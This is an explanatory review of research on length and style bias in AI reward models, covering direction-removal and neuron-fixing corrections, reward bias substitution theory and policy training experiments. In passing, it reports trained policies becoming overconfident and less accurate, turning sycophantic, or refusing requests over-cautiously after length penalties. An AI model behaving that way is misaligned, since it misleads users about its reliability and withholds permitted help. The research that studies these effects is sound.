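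They tested five reward models. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and all four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The fifth is an older DeBERTa-based model from 2023.

For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words. It then rewrote the correct solutions in a more verbose style, averaging 477 words. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the concise correct solution above the incorrect one, and how often it scored the verbose correct solution above the same incorrect one. If verbosity has no effect, the two rates should be equal.

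| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Verbose solution wins after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa showed the traditional length bias. It did no better than chance on the concise solutions, but it scored the verbose correct solution above the much shorter incorrect one 83.7% of the time. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they curated their training data to remove a preference for verbosity.

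That explanation is plausible, but the rewrites changed more than length, because the instruction asked for more explanation, detailed steps and additional context. A reader might reasonably find 477 words on a simple sum less clear than 171. A small language model that writes almost three times as much also has more chances to make a mistake, and Fein and colleagues describe checking the original solutions but not the rewritten ones. The drop in accuracy is therefore the combined effect of everything the rewrites changed.

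### The sign depends on the dataset

The newer models gave longer responses higher scores on RewardBench 2, so they don't simply penalise length. The table compares the maths result with three correlations between length and reward. For the last two columns, Fein and colleagues calculated the correlation among 64 responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts.

| Reward model | Verbose minus concise, GSM8K | RewardBench 2, all responses | AlpacaEval, same prompt | GSM8K, same question |
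|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 points | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 points | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 points | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 points | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Only DeBERTa has the same sign throughout. AllenAI-Llama-8B has the largest penalty for verbose maths solutions and a clearly positive correlation on RewardBench 2.

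These results are compatible because they measure different things. The RewardBench 2 correlation pools responses to different prompts, so it has the same problems as the naive difference. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes the prompt offsets but not the differences in quality. Only the first column comes from deliberate changes to the text, and it covers one kind of task, in which extra words rarely help.

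Fein and colleagues show that four newer reward models give lower scores to heavily expanded solutions to easy maths problems. The claim that newer reward models penalise length is too broad, because these four could still reward extra length in answers to open-ended questions.

### A linear correction

Fein and colleagues then removed the part of each model's internal representation that distinguishes verbose from concise solutions. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that represents a response in the model's last layer, just before the model turns it into a reward. They averaged $h$ over verbose correct solutions and over concise ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$. The corrected representation is

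$$h'=h-(p^{\top}h)\,p,$$

which removes the component of $h$ along $p$ and leaves the rest alone. The reward model then scores $h'$ in the usual way, so nobody has to retrain it.

For a model with a linear final layer, $r=w^{\top}h+b$, we can work out what this does. The corrected reward is

$$r'=r-(w^{\top}p)(p^{\top}h).$$

Let $g$ be the distance between the two averages, so that their difference is $gp$. Before the correction, verbose solutions score $g\,w^{\top}p$ more than concise ones on average. After it, the gap is

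$$g\,w^{\top}p-(w^{\top}p)(p^{\top}gp)=0,$$

because $p^{\top}p=1$. The correction therefore makes the average scores exactly equal on the texts used to construct it, whatever caused the gap. If the verbose solutions also contain more explanation or harder words, the correction removes the average effect of those too.

If a reward for length and a penalty on complexity cancel in the rewritten texts, the average gap is already zero, so $w^{\top}p=0$ and the correction leaves every score unchanged.

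On new maths problems, the correction narrowed the gap for all five models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B it fell from 25.0 points to 6.4, and for Skywork-Llama-8B only from 7.5 to 5.5. DeBERTa's gap almost disappeared, but its accuracy after the correction was below 50% for both versions, so it still wasn't useful for judging maths.

After the correction, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues report that this is not meaningfully worse, but they allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points. On the same benchmark, the correction reduced DeBERTa's correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44. By that measure, the correction would appear to have worsened AllenAI-Llama-8B's length bias. Lamparth and colleagues later tested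 the correction for side effects on other attributes.

The same technique worked well for expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the technique removed most of that loss. It didn't work for sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement with the user also reduced agreement when the user was right. This is presumably because the models use some of the same information to recognise correct answers.

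Fein and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling with 64 responses per prompt. For AlpacaEval, they built a new direction from the longest and shortest responses to each of 293 prompts and tested it on 512 other prompts. The average size of the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. With Huang and colleagues' length curve, it was 0.12. The curve reduced the correlation across all prompts together from 0.32 to 0.04, but best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt. For three of the Skywork models, the curve turned a positive same-prompt correlation into a negative one.

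Four of the five models chose slightly better responses after correction, with length-controlled win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% against the uncorrected models' choices. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose worse ones, with a win rate of 46.2%. On maths problems, average best-of-N accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four newer models changed by at most 0.2 points.

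## Does correcting one attribute effect create another?

Correcting one attribute effect can create another. If a developer removes a reward for length, a policy trained on the corrected scores may also become simpler, more confident or less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting for one attribute pushes the policy toward other attributes correlated with the first. Their paper contains a theory of when this happens, a training experiment and a review of 30 published corrections. The theory is better supported than the explanation of the experiment.

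### Removing one feature from the score

The theory describes each response by a list of measured features, $\Phi=(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K)$, such as length and complexity. Lamparth and colleagues define the reward model's linear reliance on these features, for a fixed set of test responses, as

$$g=\big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi R].$$

The reliance consists of the coefficients of the weighted sum of features that best predicts the reward, as in an ordinary multiple regression without a constant term. In the cancellation example, where length has an effect of +0.6 and complexity an effect of −1, the reliance is (0.6, −1). The regression finds both effects because it includes both features.

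The correction subtracts one feature's contribution:

$$R'=R-g_i\,\phi_i.$$

On the same test responses, $R'$ has zero reliance on feature $i$ and the same reliance as before on all the others. Removing length from the cancellation example leaves a reward model that only penalises complexity.

The measured reliance on an attribute depends on the responses and the list of features as well as on the reward model. Unless the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, a different set of responses will give different coefficients, so a correction that removes the effect of length on one set will leave some of it on another.

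### A new penalty, or a change in the policy?

Subtracting a multiple of length from the reward model's scores can't add a penalty on complexity, because two responses of equal length lose the same amount and the gap between their scores doesn't change. The complexity of the policy's responses can still change, however.

A simple model from the paper shows how. Suppose that the features of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero, variance one and correlation matrix $\Sigma$, and that the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights $c$. The policy that maximises the standard training objective, with drift penalty $\beta$, then has average features

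$$\frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}.$$

Now take the cancellation example, with a correlation of 0.6 between length and complexity in the policy's own responses and $\beta=1$. Training changes the averages by these amounts, in standard deviations:

| Reward | Weight on length | Weight on complexity | Change in length | Change in complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | −1 | 0 | −0.64 |
| Length removed | 0 | −1 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

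With the original reward, training doesn't change the average answer length. After the correction, the policy writes shorter and simpler answers. The original reward already penalized complexity, but its reward for length offset part of that penalty.

In general, removing a weight of $g_1$ on length changes the average of feature $j$ by $-g_1\Sigma_{1j}/\beta$. The correction therefore raises confidence if shorter answers from this policy tend to be more confident, and lowers it if they tend to be less confident. The reward for confidence itself does not change in this model, so it is a little misleading to say that pressure "moves" from length to confidence.

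Corrections that alter the inside of a reward model are different, because they can create a new effect. Fein and colleagues' correction removes a direction $p$ from the model's internal representation $h$ before the final weights $w$ turn it into a score. Suppose that making a text more complex moves $h$ by $\delta$ along $p$. The correction then changes the effect of complexity by

$$-(w^{\top}p)\,\delta.$$

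With $w^{\top}p=0.5$ and $\delta=0.6$, the change is −0.3, and a model whose scores did not depend on complexity would start to penalise it. Retraining can have a similar result, and Reber and colleagues suspect this happened to OffsetBias.

A researcher can tell the two cases apart by scoring the same pairs of complex and simple rewrites with both the original and the corrected reward model. If the average score gap between the complex and simple versions changes, the correction has altered the effect of complexity. If the gap stays the same but the policy's language changes, the change comes from how the policy responds to the scores. The two versions in each pair need to be the same length, because a length correction changes the gap in any pair that differs in length.

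### Why scores on a fixed test set can't settle it

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the true quality of the responses changed and whether any spurious feature other than the corrected one changed. A feature is spurious if quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known.

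| Change in true quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can mean that the correction was too strong, or that the removed feature carried real information about quality. The paper suggests applying only a fraction of the correction to find out which. The full correction was too strong if some fraction of it improves the policy, and it removed something useful if no fraction does.

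The paper's main theorem is that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish success, success with a side effect, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if someone knows the true quality of every test response. This is because the outcome also depends on the starting policy, which the test set needn't resemble.

The proof constructs an example with three features. To make it concrete, call them length, confidence and accuracy. True quality is accuracy, the reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. The features are uncorrelated in the test set. Four starting policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their responses. With $\beta=1$, and 0.1 as a sample value for one correlation that the proof leaves open, the results are:

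| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are identical. The definition of substitution covers a change in either direction, so the third row counts as substitution even though confidence goes down, which means the policy hasn't started to exploit confidence in place of length.

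The theorem shows that test scores can fail, but not that they're useless. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on increasingly noisy labels and optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and policy results was 0.75 with best-of-N and 0.61 with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. In a smaller comparison by Ivison and colleagues (2024), the reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the worst of four policies, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. But the four policies' average results were within 1.2 points of each other and came from single training runs. So accuracy on a test set is a decent guide to which reward model to use, but it leaves much of the difference in policy results unexplained.

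A second theorem shows that measuring the true quality and the spurious features of responses from both trained policies would be enough to determine the outcomes. This is close to true by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes. They are hard to get, since nobody has direct access to true quality and no list of spurious features is complete. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two starting policies from different model families. They also recommend reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores, which affects training even when the rankings stay the same.

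The exception is when the test responses come from the starting policy itself and $\beta$ is known. A researcher can then weight each response by $\exp(R/\beta)$ to estimate what the trained policy would do. This works badly when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes.

### A length penalty during training

To test for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a penalty on the number of tokens $n$:

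$$R'=R-\lambda\,\frac{n}{100}.$$

They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, each with four random seeds, and trained every run for 600 steps on general prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Then they tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. On TriviaQA, the policy also output the probability that its answer was right.

| | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
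|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and left MMLU accuracy unchanged. But the policy trained with the strongest penalty ($\lambda=8$) got far more TriviaQA questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became less useful for predicting which answers were right. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence where they started, so the penalty caused the change. The result for $\lambda=4$ is in the same direction but is at or near the threshold of statistical significance. Even at $\lambda=8$, the 95% confidence interval for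 TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52.

The paper accurately describes the result as a trade of length for overconfidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from a drop in accuracy.

It is less clear why the penalty had this effect. Lamparth and colleagues point to evidence that reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and argue that a length penalty removes those expressions. The penalty is the same for confident and doubtful answers of the same length, but when $\lambda=8$, adding a ten-token expression of doubt lowers the score by an extra 0.8 points, so the policy gains more by leaving it out. This would explain a rise in confidence. It doesn't obviously explain why the policy gets facts wrong, and the researchers didn't test whether, on the policy's new responses, the reward depended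 more on confidence.

Another possibility is that a strong penalty damaged the policy's open-ended answers and slightly raised confidence as a by-product. The MMLU result is weak evidence against this, because MMLU answers are single letters, which a length penalty can hardly shorten. The policy trained on general prompts, but Lamparth and colleagues measured quality on trivia questions and don't report whether its answers to the general prompts got better or worse.

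The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one training dataset, and it didn't measure complexity. Other penalised policies may change in other ways. When Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three larger models with a similar penalty, the policies began to refuse requests over-cautiously, as Lamparth and colleagues report. That's nearly the opposite of overconfidence, though Miao and colleagues showed these refusals only through examples.

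A length penalty could plausibly increase sycophancy too. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the post. If the same were true of a policy's own responses, a length penalty would favour endorsement. The training experiment found no clear change in sycophancy, but it tested only whether the policy gave in when a user objected to a factual answer, which is a different behaviour.

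### How a correction can pass its own test

Lamparth et al. also examined how Huang et al.'s length curve and Fein et al.'s removal of a direction affect best-of-N sampling. They used the same five reward models as Fein et al. and sampled 64 answers per prompt.

On AlpacaEval, the length curve reduces the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all responses are pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation after correction is negative for four of the five reward models. On GSM8K maths problems, it is positive for all five.

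| Reward model | Same-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Win rate after correction | Same-question correlation, GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 → 0.05 | 50.4% | 0.30 → 0.02 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 48.7% | 0.03 → 0.15 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 50.1% | 0.02 → 0.11 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | 48.2% | −0.01 → 0.13 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
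| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | 51.2% | −0.02 → 0.07 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

The win rate compares the answers chosen after the correction with those chosen before it, so 50% means no change.

Differences between prompts can produce this pattern. Suppose that the reward rises by $w$ per unit of length among answers to the same prompt, and by $b$ when answers to all prompts are pooled. Subtracting the pooled trend leaves a slope of

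$$w-b$$

within each prompt. If the prompts that attract long answers also have higher scores in general, $b$ is larger than $w$ and the corrected model favours short answers. In a set of maths problems, the hard ones probably get longer solutions and lower scores, which makes $b$ negative and leaves a reward for length. This explanation fits the signs in the table, but Lamparth and colleagues didn't test it.

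The correction had little effect on quality. The corrected models' AlpacaEval choices ranged from 1.8 points below parity to 1.2 above, and the only large loss was 3.6 points on maths, for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Nobody measured confidence, sycophancy or complexity in the chosen answers, so the losses could come from overcorrection or from one attribute effect replacing another.

Fein and colleagues' correction did better in the same test, but the comparison favors it because its direction came from long and short answers to the same prompt, while the length curve pools all prompts. Fein and Lamparth also co-wrote both papers.

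### Corrections that try to leave content alone

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't measure enough other attributes to rule out a side effect, and the remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. None measured confidence in the policy's responses.

The newer methods mostly try to remove a bias without removing the content that goes with it. Two methods from 2026 edit a reward model after it has been trained. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) adjusts some of the model's neurons, and *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's final layer. The table compares them with methods that change the training. CROME is the method from *Robust Reward Modeling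 via Causal Rubrics*.

| Correction | How it tries to spare content | Other attributes measured in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Learns separate scores for length and quality | None |
| Bu and colleagues' adaptive method | Adapts the length correction instead of applying it uniformly | None |
| CROME | Trains on counterfactual rewrites of responses | Length and refusals |
| Kim, Oh and Lee | Trains on counterfactual pairs aimed at length | None |
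| Shinoda and colleagues | Fixes a small share of neurons at typical values | None beyond length, which is one of its targets |
| Liu and colleagues | Edits the final layer within a limit on lost accuracy | Verbosity and sycophancy |

ODIN, by Chen and colleagues (2024), gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one to correlate with length and the other not to, and developers use only the second. According to Lamparth and colleagues, policies trained this way scored higher than ordinary ones at the same response length. But an output that must be uncorrelated with length can't fully reward content that takes more words. Bu and colleagues (2025) found that both a two-output model and training on length-balanced data lowered accuracy, and that the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

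The policy trained with length-balanced data also did badly, winning 25% of comparisons and losing 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training. Bu and colleagues' adaptive method and Kim, Oh and Lee's counterfactual pairs (2026) both improved the policy, but we don't know what else changed in either case.

RewardExplainer uses ratings to check the rewrites for off-target changes, but these ratings don't show how a policy would respond to a corrected reward model.

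Shinoda and colleagues look for neurons whose activity correlates with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt. When the reward model scores a response, their method replaces those neurons' values with the median values from a validation set. This replacement is a causal intervention, as they say, but they choose the neurons by correlation. Because complete answers are longer, the chosen neurons could include one that responds to completeness.

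Their tests on RM-Bench show how an average can hide an overcorrection. The answer with the more elaborate style is the better one in the benchmark's easy pairs and the worse one in its hard pairs.

| FsfairX | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| With the length curve | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| With neurons fixed | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

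The length curve left overall accuracy the same, but the model went from favouring elaborate answers too much to favouring plain ones too much. Fixing neurons avoided this reversal, largely because it changed only about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons.

The neuron method unexpectedly reduced accuracy slightly on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraph breaks, even though paragraph breaks were one of its targets. Accuracy fell from 75.6% to 74.9% for FsfairX and from 90.7% to 89.6% for a smaller model. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the interventions for different biases may interfere with each other.

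They also used FsfairX, corrected with the neuron method, to choose training pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The resulting policy had an ordinary AlpacaEval win rate of 51.2%, compared with 49.7% for the uncorrected reward model and 47.1% for the length curve. With length controlled, the length curve did best at 43.1%, followed by the neuron method at 39.5% and the uncorrected model at 37.8%. Which correction looks better depends on whether the extra content in longer answers counts as quality.

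Liu and colleagues' method, BiasReducer, trains detectors for attributes such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, but not complexity. For each attribute it finds the direction $C_a$ in which the internal representation varies with the detector, and adjusts the final weights:

$$w_a=w-\lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C_a}{C_a^{\top}C_a+\epsilon}\,C_a,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With $\lambda=1$ this removes almost all of the model's weight along $C_a$. The method chooses the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out data within a limit. For a new dataset, it then picks the attributes that seem to influence the scores most, without needing to know which responses people prefer. The detectors learn partly from rewrites, and a separate part of the training absorbs changes that all the rewrites share, which is the same problem that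 RATE's double rewrites address.

The evidence on how BiasReducer affects the trained policy is better than for most of these methods. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train one policy with the original RM-Mistral-7B reward model and another with an edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the policies' responses.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
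| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both policies became less verbose and less sycophantic and maintained their quality, so a correction can shorten answers without increasing sycophancy. But the table can't rule out the problem from the length-penalty experiment, because it includes neither stated confidence nor a separate test of factual accuracy.

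The gains on reward-model benchmarks are harder to interpret. Across five reward models, BiasReducer raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%. On another set of pairs, in which style conflicts with human preference, it raised average accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8%. A correction that simply penalised elaborate style would also do well on such pairs, as the length curve did. Accuracy on the easy pairs therefore matters as much as accuracy on the hard ones for distinguishing a fairer reward model from one with the opposite bias.
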